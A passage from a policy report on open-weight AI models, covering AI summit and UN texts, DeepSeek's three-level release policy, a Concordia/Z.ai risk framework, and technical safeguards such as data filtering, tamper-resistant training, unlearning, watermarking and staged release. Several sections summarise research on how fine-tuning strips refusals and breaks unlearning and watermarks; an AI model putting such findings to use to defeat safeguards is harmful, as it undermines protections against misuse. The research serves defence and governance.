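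The working group on safe and trusted AI proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and methods for testing models, aimed at developing countries. The declaration recognises a "Trusted AI Commons" with a very similar purpose. If the two are the same project, some of the safety work survived because its supporters dropped the word "safety" from its name.

Work that began at the first two summits has also continued outside the declarations. Britain created its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. The American institute became CAISI in June 2025. Both now concentrate on threats to national security such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, the dangers that the Bletchley signatories stressed. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Companies have kept writing the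 kind of safety plans they promised in Seoul, and 12 published or updated one in 2025.

The governments' plan to set common thresholds has fared worst. The institutes can measure how well an open model attacks a simulated network, but the governments never agreed at the summits on what result should stop a developer from publishing the model.

### What the International AI Safety Report concludes about open weights

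The figure of 12 companies comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The governments at Bletchley Park requested the series, and the second edition came out just before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed. The published list of countries that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, asks for "responsible openness of AI models", a clearer commitment than anything in the declaration his government negotiated days later.

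Bengio and colleagues call open weights critical for letting most of the world take part in AI development, because the cost of training could otherwise shut out communities in poor regions. They also see dangers beyond the loss of safeguards and the fact that released weights cannot be recalled. For example, an attacker can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, and anyone who builds a product on open weights inherits their flaws.

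Removing harmful material from a model's training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. Hosting sites can take down a dangerous model, which deters casual misusers but not determined ones. It is still unclear who should be held responsible for the harm when someone modifies an open model and misuses it.

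Their overall conclusion depends on how capable the model is. If it is too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of publishing it may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. To avoid catastrophic harm, developers "should not release models without evaluating risks", and an open-weight model needs extra tests because attackers can retrain it.

Bengio and colleagues say they make no specific policy recommendations, but this comes close to being one. Neither it nor Dario Amodei's proposal for compulsory tests specifies how bad a result must be to stop a release.

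Their evidence stops in December 2025, before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Mittal wrote in May 2026 that the pressing question was no longer whether to embrace open-source AI but how countries could use it. That still seems right for most models, but whether to embrace open release is again in question for a model that can turn a browser flaw into a working attack.

### Shanghai, and the talks between Washington and Beijing

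China has its own gathering, the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Paris signatories named the 2025 conference as one of the events at which they would follow up their commitments, although commentators often treat it as a rival to the summits. There, in July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and said China would share its technology with others, especially in the global South. The action plan China published alongside his speech supported cross-border open-source communities and safety guidelines for them.

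Poorer countries have good reason to like this offer, because Chinese companies had already published usable models. Sunbird, for example, downloaded Qwen without a charter or a summit. But the offer lasts only as long as the companies and the Chinese government want it to, and the export controls that China drafted in October 2026 would require a licence to export its largest models. A new organisation would make the supply more secure if its rules gave members a right to the weights, but members with only a seat at meetings in Shanghai would still depend on China's goodwill.

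The two largest AI powers have also talked directly. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American side announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on "super intelligence". The Chinese statement called it simply an AI dialogue. These arrangements set no rule for open release, but the incident channel could still matter for open models, for instance if hackers in one country used a model from the other in a serious attack.

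### Do any of the texts choose between access and safety?

GLM-5.3 is a good test of the summit texts because both defenders and attackers had reasons to want it. Z.ai could have asked in August 2026 whether those texts allowed it to publish the model's weights.

Under the Bletchley text, Z.ai would have been expected to take safety testing seriously, which it could do and still publish its model. Under the Seoul ministers' statement, the question would have been whether the risk was severe, but there was no threshold for judging that, and China hadn't joined. Under the Paris statement, Z.ai would have had to follow Chinese rules, which did not yet require a licence. The signatories in New Delhi favoured openness "where appropriate", and Z.ai evidently considered it appropriate for its model.

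Z.ai could therefore have published the model or kept it closed without contradicting any of the summit agreements. The Paris wording leaves the decision to each government within its own borders, which is a weak answer because a model can cross borders as easily as any other file. The Seoul plan would have settled more, because it gave safety priority above a certain level of danger and left developers free below it, but the ministers never set that level.

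For most models, the summit texts' goals of access and safety do not conflict. A model that translates Swahili health advice and cannot provide useful information about viruses widens access without endangering anyone, and 90 countries can easily agree that they want more such models. The next summit, in Switzerland in 2027, may focus on models like these. Mittal expects it to discuss Apertus, a Swiss open-source model, as an example of shared infrastructure that countries can adapt to their own needs. Apertus suits that purpose, but it is not a frontier model, so governments could agree to share it without deciding what to do about the next GLM.

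## What has the United Nations process done about open models?

All 193 member states can take part in talks at the United Nations, whereas the host of an AI summit chooses whom to invite. Since 2024 the member states have built a separate UN process, with a compact, a General Assembly resolution, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue. The process has included open models from the start, mainly as a way to help poorer countries. Governments have not yet used it to decide when a developer should keep a model's weights private.

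### Open models in the Compact and the resolution

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding statement of shared aims for digital technology, at a UN summit in September 2024. It classes open AI models as "digital public goods", along with open-source software and open data, provided that they respect privacy, comply with international law and do no harm. The governments also promised to form partnerships to widen access to open models, open training data and computing power.

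The condition about harm is easy to apply to a table of rainfall measurements but much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which may help both a nurse and a fraudster. Depending on how strictly it is read, the condition could exclude almost every capable open model or none of them, and the Compact doesn't specify who should decide.

It also says little about concentration of control. McNeil (2026) notes in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that an earlier UN report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, warned about the small number of private companies that hold AI capabilities. Governments largely left that concern out of the text they adopted.

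Member states agreed in the Compact to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. The General Assembly established the Dialogue in resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The same resolution created the panel and lists seven themes for the Dialogue, starting with safe, secure and trustworthy AI and ending with "the development of open-source software, open data and open artificial intelligence models".

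For the first Dialogue, the United Nations sorted the seven themes into four groups. It put open models with building skills and computing capacity in developing countries, and safe AI with making different countries' rules compatible. Someone who wanted to explain how an open model had helped a clinic therefore belonged in a different session from someone worried about hackers. Delegates could raise misuse in the session on access, but the grouping made it easier to discuss open models without asking who would supervise them.

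The resolution also limits the panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters. This excludes some of the hardest cases in the open-weights debate, such as an army adapting a downloaded model for its own use.

### How the scientific panel treats openness

The panel's 40 members serve independently of any government or company. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's job is to describe the evidence and the disagreements among scientists without telling governments what to do.

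Besides its figures on concentration, the panel's preliminary report of July 2026 has a table that compares four degrees of openness. This is a shortened version:

| | Proprietary | Open-weight | Open-source | Open development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is open | Nothing substantial | The final weights | The weights and some of what is needed to reproduce them, such as training data | The whole process |
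| Control by outsiders | None | Medium | Medium to high | Maximum |
| Developer's ability to limit misuse | Maximum but currently insufficient | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

Each side could quote half of the first entry in the bottom row. Closed developers can do more than anyone else to limit misuse, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thinks what they do is not enough.

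The rest of that row implies, oddly, that publishing only the weights, as most open developers do, is a poor compromise. If the ratings are right, a developer that publishes weights gives up nearly all its power to limit misuse, and publishing the training data as well would give outsiders more control with almost no further loss of safety.

That conclusion is too simple, because the training data could help someone restore an ability the developer had tried to leave out. The row also covers only developers. A company that hosts an open model can still filter requests and ban users, so "almost none" describes the developer's position better than society's. The rating of "none" for outsiders' control over closed models is also slightly too low, since some customers can fine-tune a closed model on the developer's servers.

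The panel doesn't keep to its own categories. A separate passage on "open-source" AI includes Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek's models, most of which belong in the open-weight category. There the panel describes open-source systems as transparent enough for outsiders to audit. This is a fair description of BLOOM, which the BigScience research consortium built collaboratively and released in 2022, but it is much less true of a model whose training data remains secret.

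The panel is clearest about the "sovereignty advantage" of open weights, which is that a country can keep sensitive data at home and the developer cannot revoke access. Developers in the global South have adapted open models to predict crop yields and to interpret medical images where patients receive care. They can also build on computing that someone else has already paid for, which limits the environmental impact.

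The panel weighs this against the loss of safeguards and monitoring, which creates a "safety and security gap" between open and closed models. It says addressing this gap is important so that countries can still benefit from open weights as models become capable of threatening national infrastructure.

But the panel rates the protection around closed models as insufficient, so making open models equally safe would not be enough by its own standard. It mentions several ways to make progress: testing models before publication, helping communities assess the models they adapt, and using the UN to coordinate safety standards. It doesn't say what test result should stop a release, and its mandate would make it difficult to do so.

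Some of the panel's other findings make the task look harder. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English, and safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse. The panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses a local language and a mobile-money service. A team that adapts an open model to such a language should therefore retest its safety in that language. But the panel reports that most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

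The panel also cites research that found people can fine-tune even small open models to be as persuasive as frontier ones. A rule that applied only to models above a certain size would not address this danger.

The panel says it can't yet draw confident conclusions about biological and chemical attacks by non-state groups. AI is reducing the expertise such an attack would require, but the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Supporters of compulsory testing and those who would wait for evidence of harm disagree most about this risk.

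### Two days in Geneva

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 1,000 companies, charities, universities and other organisations also attended. Few meetings on AI had included so many governments. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

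The organisers had spent six months collecting opinions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that they received more than 1,500 written submissions and that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. More than half the submissions came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so concern about safety was probably not confined to rich countries.

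The rankings cover only the views of people who chose to write in, and those people didn't all mean the same thing by safety. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) urged the Dialogue to move beyond the "narrow focus" on AI safety at earlier summits and to deal with harms that people already suffer, especially in the global South. A government could agree with this and want either strict tests for open models or no tests at all.

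António Guterres opened the meeting with four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026)). He did not list openness, although open models might help with capacity and transparency.

Government speeches resumed on the second afternoon. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript made by speech-recognition software, lists the first eight speakers in that part of the session as Germany, the European Union, Chad, Thailand, Indonesia, Chile, the Maldives and Rwanda. None of them mentioned open-weight or open-source models. This suggests that these ministers had other priorities for their few minutes on the main stage, but it doesn't show that governments ignored the subject, which had its own place in the thematic sessions.

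Several of them described problems that open models could help solve. Indonesia's minister asked for access to computing power and support for AI in local languages. Ali Ihusaan, the Maldives' minister, wanted "local capability rather than permanent dependency". Chad's minister complained that the development of AI was in very few hands. An open model could help with Indonesia's and the Maldives' requests, but it wouldn't give Chad a say in what the leading companies build next.

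The German minister, Karsten Wildberger, said AI should be accessible to everyone and should not allow dangerous misuse. He didn't say which aim should come first when a developer has to choose. Indonesia's minister came closer to an answer with the principle "capacity before compliance". The principle makes some sense, because a country without engineers can't carry out a safety test that a treaty requires. But if that country adapts open models before it learns to test them, its people will bear the risk in the meantime.

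The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which they saw views beginning to converge:

1. AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
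3. Everyone must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

The list doesn't mention open models, even though they were one of the seven themes in the resolution. It also doesn't mention tests before release, dangerous capabilities or the power of the leading companies. Most groups outside government had put safety first, but the only specific harms on the list are those to children.

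These subjects may still have come up in Geneva, because the list covers only the points on which the co-chairs saw emerging agreement. The full summary also describes the main discussions. A government that wants to restrict dangerous open models and one that wants to download them could both accept all four points.

According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups had asked for the summary to include "red lines", or outright prohibitions, including bans on mass surveillance using faces and other bodily features, manipulative design, and AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The last ban could have ruled out some open releases. None of the four areas of convergence contains a prohibition.

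Under the first and second areas, access to AI is not enough. CADE reports that the summary stresses the capacity to "develop, shape and govern AI", particularly in developing countries. A cheap API could provide access, but to develop and shape AI, a country usually needs systems it can modify and people who know how to modify them.

### The proposed Global Fund on AI

In the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways to pay for building that capacity and to consider a Global Fund on AI, an idea from his advisers. Guterres set a target of $3 billion in a speech in New Delhi in February 2026. In July the panel still described the fund as a proposal and said it "may help" countries pool the resources they need.

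The target is not a budget, and no one is obliged to pay it. In Geneva, Indonesia's minister also asked for a "voluntary financing mechanism", which is realistic because the UN cannot tax AI companies. Donors can therefore decide how much to give, and they probably have some influence over how the money is used.

If the fund raised the whole $3 billion and divided it equally among the 118 countries that the panel says are missing from the major discussions, each would get about $25 million. That is far too little to train a frontier model, but it could help a country run and adapt an open-weight one. A system able to run Kimi K3 costs roughly $0.7 million to $1.3 million, which would leave most of the money for engineers, electricity, local-language data and safety tests. A system for a smaller model would cost much less.

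It would also need to spend the money well, and the UN's existing work is scattered. In Geneva, UN officials presented a catalogue of 623 AI projects across 66 UN bodies. Only 87, or 14%, involved more than one body. The catalogue listed 508 AI tools and 498 pieces of research, compared with 152 for training and reports on results. A new fund that paid for more separate tools would do little for a ministry that lacks people to run them.

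### Does spreading AI entrench the companies that sell it?

McNeil, a doctoral student at McMaster University in Canada, thinks the fund could make dependence worse. He argues that the UN is pursuing incompatible goals. It condemns the concentration of AI in a few companies, but it also wants AI to spread quickly through poorer countries and relies on private investment to pay for much of this. The companies best placed to provide the computing power, models and training are often those whose dominance the UN criticizes.

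Building data centres at home may not solve the problem, because a local firm could own the building and still fill it with Nvidia's chips, rent cloud services from Amazon or Microsoft and run OpenAI's models. If the same companies contributed to the Global Fund by donating computing time or access to their models, the countries the fund helped would gain access to AI but become more reliant on the donors.

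The panel's own report gives McNeil some support. It says that wider access to computing would make poorer countries less dependent and open "new markets for suppliers". It also suggests cheaper API access and computing credits for local developers. These would help a start-up this year, but the supplier could raise the price or end the offer once the start-up's product depended on it.

Estonia shows how easily this can happen, even in a rich country with a strong record in digital government. In the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, a transcript from Geneva, President Alar Karis says his country was too small to build its own AI platform for schools, so it worked with OpenAI and Google. They made a special version that discusses a pupil's question instead of just giving the answer. Estonia also trained its teachers to use AI. If the companies withdrew, the teachers would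 keep their training, but the schools would presumably have to find another platform.

McNeil also criticises the panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control over computing power, data and models. This is partly a criticism of the panel's mandate, because the General Assembly told it not to prescribe policy. At least one panel member does not expect the market to spread AI's benefits. At the report's launch, Ressa said that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits" (United Nations (2026)).

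A better reply is that AI doesn't have to spread in the way McNeil describes. He never discusses open-weight models, which are an obvious way to get AI without a continuing relationship with its developer. A fund could pay a health service to download a model, collect questions in the local language and train its own staff. The health service would keep the model, the questions and the trained staff if the donors left. It could also move its data and skills to a different model later, which would be harder if the money had bought three years of credits with one company.

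A country that refused to adopt AI until someone had broken up the leading companies might wait many years, and meanwhile its patients and pupils would go without whatever help AI could have given them. Refusing would also do little to weaken the companies, which earn most of their money elsewhere.

This reply doesn't fully answer McNeil's objection, because the health service would probably still run its model on Nvidia's chips and rely on a foreign developer for the next version. He is right that spreading AI and reducing concentration are separate goals, but he goes too far in assuming that quick adoption must strengthen the dominant firms, since that depends largely on what the money buys.

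The fund's managers could ask whether each project would survive if its main supplier left. Jacaranda's service for mothers in Kenya would survive as long as its current model remained good enough. Projects that rely on donated API credits would usually fail this test. Asking this would also expose weaker cases of "open" AI, such as a project that uses an open model but depends entirely on one foreign company to host it.

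### What the UN can't do, and what is planned for New York

McNeil accepts that the UN cannot pass binding resolutions to redistribute control over AI. The General Assembly can recommend a policy, but governments may ignore it. The Security Council can bind governments in matters of peace and security, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

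The panel and the Dialogue have even weaker powers. They can't demand test results from a developer, stop it from publishing a model or fine it for a dangerous release. The European Commission can do some of these things within the European market. To learn how a closed model behaves, the panel depends on published research and whatever the developer chooses to disclose. It can examine an open model directly if it finds the staff and computing power.

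The UN can offer regular meetings and a common body of evidence. The panel describes existing forums, including the AI summits, as partial and ad hoc, and suggests a permanent UN platform where developers, scientists and governments could talk. Such a platform would give small countries a chance to question the companies whose models they use, but it wouldn't oblige the companies to change anything.

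The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to lead the Dialogue. The panel's first comprehensive report, also due in 2027, will inform the discussion. The Compact is due for a high-level review during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Governments could use the review to clarify what it means for an open model to "do no harm".

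Governments could also give the panel a more specific job. It plans short reports on subjects such as the environment, child safety and how well existing rules work. Its examples do not include open weights, but the list is not final and the panel says it will accept tasks from member states. Governments could ask it which tests reliably show that a model is dangerous to publish, and how far experts agree on which results should cause alarm. The panel could give governments specific findings to debate without telling any country where to set the limit.

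## Can a release be widely available and still supervised?

Governments have yet to ask the UN panel which test results should stop a release, but DeepSeek, one of the best-known open developers, has written its own answer. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy that for the first time lets it withhold a model's weights on safety grounds. It had no agreed rule to copy. In February, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, reviewed the European Union, the United States, China and Britain and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to publish an advanced model's weights.

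Nobody can supervise a copy of a model on a private machine. Proposals to combine wide access with oversight therefore focus on the decision to publish, the weights, who receives them, or who owns the model.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek compares each new model with models that already exist. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out the three levels:

- **L1.** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish the weights.
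- **L2.** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the global frontier. DeepSeek must check it against the company's red lines (outcomes it considers unacceptable), reduce the risks and formally approve the release. Before publishing the weights, it must also test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release.
- **L3.** The model matches or beats the global frontier. DeepSeek must keep the weights private unless it can show, and record internally, a sufficient margin of safety between the remaining risk and the red lines.

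DeepSeek assigns separate levels for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with mediocre overall scores can therefore reach L3 if it is unusually good at hacking. DeepSeek tests models for open release without the filters that protect its online service.

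Approval to offer a model through a website or API doesn't cover releasing its weights, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that if a model fails at L3, DeepSeek can delay the release, publish a different version or limit some of the model's abilities. DeepSeek can still sell access to the original model.

A model's level under DeepSeek's policy can depend on which test is used. The policy doesn't apply to GLM-5.3, which belongs to Z.ai, but Z.ai's own results would have put the model in two different levels. GLM-5.3 beat the leading closed models at finding known flaws, which points to L3, but did worse at turning flaws into working attacks, which points to L2. A company that wants to publish its model has a reason to prefer the test that points to L2.

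A model's level also changes as other models improve. A model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview would have been L3 in April 2026. By August, when the best closed models had pulled ahead, it would have been L2, and it would drop to L1 as soon as someone published a better open model. An attacker could do the same things with it at each level. The drop to L1 makes some sense, because withholding a model achieves little once a stronger one is free to download, but the drop to L2 makes less sense, because progress at a closed company doesn't fix anybody's software.

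Only the red lines are fixed. According to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), DeepSeek says they rest mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that has barely begun. The published levels also require a red-line check only at L2 and L3. If several developers each release an L2 model, the limit for L1 rises with every release, which is the moving-baseline problem again.

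### DeepSeek judges its own case

An ethics committee oversees DeepSeek's AI risk management policy. According to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*, the committee will have at least seven members, who may include outside experts, and the company will review the policy at least once a year. But DeepSeek chooses the tests, interprets the results and keeps the record of the safety margin.

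DeepSeek's record gives outsiders little reason to take this on trust. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices, gave DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral failing grades. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for skipping safety tests on its V3.2 model, though it said the model was probably too weak to be dangerous. DeepSeek may have tested more than it disclosed. In September 2025, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* cited an unnamed source as saying the company had evaluated its models for such risks internally.

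Secrecy of this kind is common in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to Actualno. Safety results had been published for only 3.6% of them, or about 31.

The policy is still a change. In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company would open even its most powerful models, according to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*. He also said he saw no advantage in closed ones. Five months later, the policy allows the company to depart from that plan, though it hasn't withdrawn any particular model.

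Outsiders will be able to tell more easily when DeepSeek has been too lenient in releasing a model than when it has been too strict. Anyone can download a released model and show that it is dangerous, although by then it is too late to recall it. If DeepSeek withholds the weights, outsiders can't examine them to find out whether it was too strict or used safety as a respectable reason to sell API access instead.

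The policy will probably preserve wide access to most models, and it adds a check that DeepSeek had not promised before. But it doesn't spread control, because one company still decides for everyone who might use a model or be harmed by its misuse.

### What the November framework would add

In November 2026, shortly before DeepSeek's announcement, Concordia AI and Z.ai published their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It also has three levels: a developer may publish the weights in the green zone, should restrict or stage the release in the yellow zone, and should suspend it in the red zone. DeepSeek's policy closely matches one of the framework's main ideas, that developers should usually ask which channel to use rather than whether to release a model.

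To measure danger, DeepSeek starts from a comparison with other models, while Tse and colleagues start from four conditions: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can withstand.

That is closer to what people care about, but harder to apply. A rich country with good hospitals and well-maintained software can absorb more harm than a poor one, and a downloadable model reaches both on the same day. Tse and colleagues don't specify whose resilience counts. Developers will publish very few capable models if the limit is based on the least resilient country, but if it is based on the developer's own country, people elsewhere bear a risk that nobody measured for them.

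The framework tests the model itself more rigorously than DeepSeek does. DeepSeek tests a model without the filters around it. Tse and colleagues also want developers to retrain the model the way an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to judge it by the most dangerous version a well-resourced group could make. A green-zone model must remain acceptably safe even in that version.

Tse and colleagues also want a third-party audit of any release that is more capable than the best closed models. DeepSeek's policy is broader in one respect, because it covers loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave this out of their list of risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it.

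Both documents are voluntary, and neither sets a numerical threshold for settling disputed cases. Z.ai also helped write rules that would restrain it. The framework presents the company's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good staging but does not assign the model to a zone. GLM-5.3 seems unlikely to qualify as green, given its hacking ability and Anthropic's finding that its safeguards are weak.

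If governments or an independent body adopted such a framework, oversight would improve a great deal, because developers would have to satisfy an auditor who could block a release. Control over releases would then pass from companies to whoever appointed the auditor, so poorer countries would gain a voice only if they helped make that appointment.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

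Even a strict audit can only reject a model that is already dangerous. Developers can also try to make the model safer before anyone downloads it. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, because downloaders who remove the model's refusals still can't unlock knowledge it never had.

In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on that kind of text, as an attacker might. The models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps (each an adjustment of the weights) and 300 million tokens. Earlier protections, which developers add after training, had typically failed within a few dozen steps. The filtering did not noticeably harm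 unrelated abilities.

Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 chip could do in about nine hours. The attack would therefore need very little computing power. The attacker's main difficulty would be collecting a few thousand books' worth of relevant text, which a state laboratory could do much more easily than a lone extremist.

The protection failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. A filtered model can still read and reason about a dangerous document, so filtering offers less protection if the model can search the web, as most agents can.

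Results from other experiments are mixed. Anthropic researchers filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data, which reduced the model's advantage over random guessing on questions about these weapons by about a third. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found a form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. They add that developers rarely disclose how much data they removed, so it is hard to explain why one attempt worked and another did not.

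So far, filtering has worked best on a whole field of science. It does less to prevent toxic language or to remove a narrow topic, and it may not work for hacking, where defenders need the same knowledge. In O'Brien's study, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. A developer may not discover that the filter missed something until the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again.

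One option is to train the dangerous abilities into a separate part of the model, publish the rest and give the separate part only to approved users. A model without virology, for example, would probably be much less useful to a vaccine laboratory but just as useful to a bank. Tse and colleagues say researchers have demonstrated this method only at small scale. If it worked, ordinary users would keep nearly everything they want from open weights, but the developer would hold the most powerful version and decide who else got it.

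### Safeguards that resist retraining

Developers can also try to protect a model that already has dangerous knowledge. In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues trained models by repeatedly simulating someone fine-tuning them for harmful purposes, then adjusting the weights so that the fine-tuning would fail. In their tests, the safeguards still worked after hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined this method and a similar one, and found that modest changes to how an attacker trained the model could defeat both. The original tests had made the safeguards look stronger than they were, largely because nobody had tried enough variations, while a real attacker can try as many as they like on their own copy.

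Unlearning, a related method, is meant to remove dangerous knowledge after training. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide the knowledge instead. Researchers have broken leading versions by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten examples unrelated to the forbidden subject.

Safeguards can also break by accident. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, so a health service that adapts a model to a local language may make it less safe without knowing. A safeguard that survived ordinary fine-tuning would be valuable even if a determined attacker could still remove it. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that as models get larger, the gap widens between what they do with safeguards and what they can do without them. This makes a broken safeguard more dangerous in the largest models, which cause the most concern.

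None of these methods reduces access much, and users can still run the model as they choose. But on present evidence, the methods don't justify publishing a model that would be too dangerous without them.

### Tracing modified copies

If developers can't prevent harmful changes, they might still be able to trace where a modified model came from. They can hide a pattern in the weights that survives copying, train the model to give a secret answer to a secret question, or compare two models to see whether one descends from the other. Researchers are also building a family tree of the models in public repositories.

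In 2025, Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues tested watermarks for text produced by open models and found that none of the existing methods reliably survived common changes to a model, such as fine-tuning it, merging it with another model, or storing its weights less precisely to save memory. People routinely make these changes with no intention of removing a watermark.

Tracing could still have helped identify a model in the ARTEX espionage campaign, where CrowdStrike couldn't identify one of the two that the attackers used, but it wouldn't have revealed who was using it. Tracing also does little about the thousands of modified models on Hugging Face that openly advertise their lack of refusals, since the platform doesn't need to trace those to decide whether to host them.

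A more ambitious idea is to encrypt the weights so that they run only after an authorised party unlocks them. No one has shown that this works at frontier scale. The developer would regain the power to switch off a copy, which would greatly improve oversight, but customers would lose the guarantee that nobody can withdraw their access.

### Staged release and vetted users

A developer can keep more control by opening access gradually. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August. It first let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

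Each stage of a release gives the developer a chance to notice a problem while it can still stop. But during an API stage, people use a filtered model that they can't retrain, so the developer may miss uses that become possible once people can download the weights. To learn about those uses early, the developer needs to give some outsiders the weights in advance and permission to attack the model.

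Sharing weights with a chosen group carries the risk of a leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the files online. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a model in a year, through malice or poor security, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18% with 20 recipients, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500. Vetted sharing can therefore serve a small group of auditors or defenders fairly safely, but it can't serve thousands of universities and hospitals for long without becoming an open release.

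Researchers could instead study a model remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service led by Northeastern University in the United States, already lets scientists inspect and alter the activations of large open models this way. A developer of closed models could offer similar access while keeping the model file on its own servers. This would suit a scientist who studies refusals, but not a hospital that must keep its records on site.

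Access can require computing power as well as permission. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Beyond Release* (2025) that publishing parts of a system doesn't by itself give people access to it. A Kenyan university with approval to study Kimi K3 would still need at least ten H200 chips. A vetting programme that supplied computing power could reach more of the people who now benefit least.

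Someone also has to choose the users. A developer that chooses them itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, can leave out critics and competitors. An independent body with published criteria and a right of appeal would be fairer, and it could also approve defenders in advance.

### Waiting until defences are ready

Staged release is itself a defence if people use the time to prepare. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that stronger safeguards, more resilient societies and clear thresholds for open release need to support one another. It also warns that a single serious misuse could turn the public against open models, which gives supporters of openness their own reason to wait.

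A useful delay needs an end condition that somebody can check. For a model that finds software flaws, the condition might be that developers have fixed the worst flaws it found and most users have installed the fixes. For a model with biological skills, it might be that companies selling synthetic DNA screen every order. "When it is safe" is too vague, and a developer that earns money from its API during the delay has no reason to declare it over. Setting a date for an independent review would help.

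The larger difficulty is that one developer's delay doesn't stop the others from publishing. If three companies hold back equally dangerous models for six months and a fourth publishes after one, defenders get only one month. Under DeepSeek's levels, the fourth company's release could even let DeepSeek freely publish a model it had been withholding. Delays therefore need agreement among the few, mostly Chinese developers that can build such models, and among their governments.

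Where a delay works, users wait a few months for the newest model and then have permanent access to it, so they give up much less than they would under a ban. Defenders who are not on the early-access list lose the most, and a poor country's health ministry is less likely to be on it than a large American software company.

### Public and multinational models

Under all of these measures, a company still decides what to build, but a public owner could decide differently. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. They trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,000 languages, and excluded text from websites that had asked AI developers not to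 use it, even text collected before the request.

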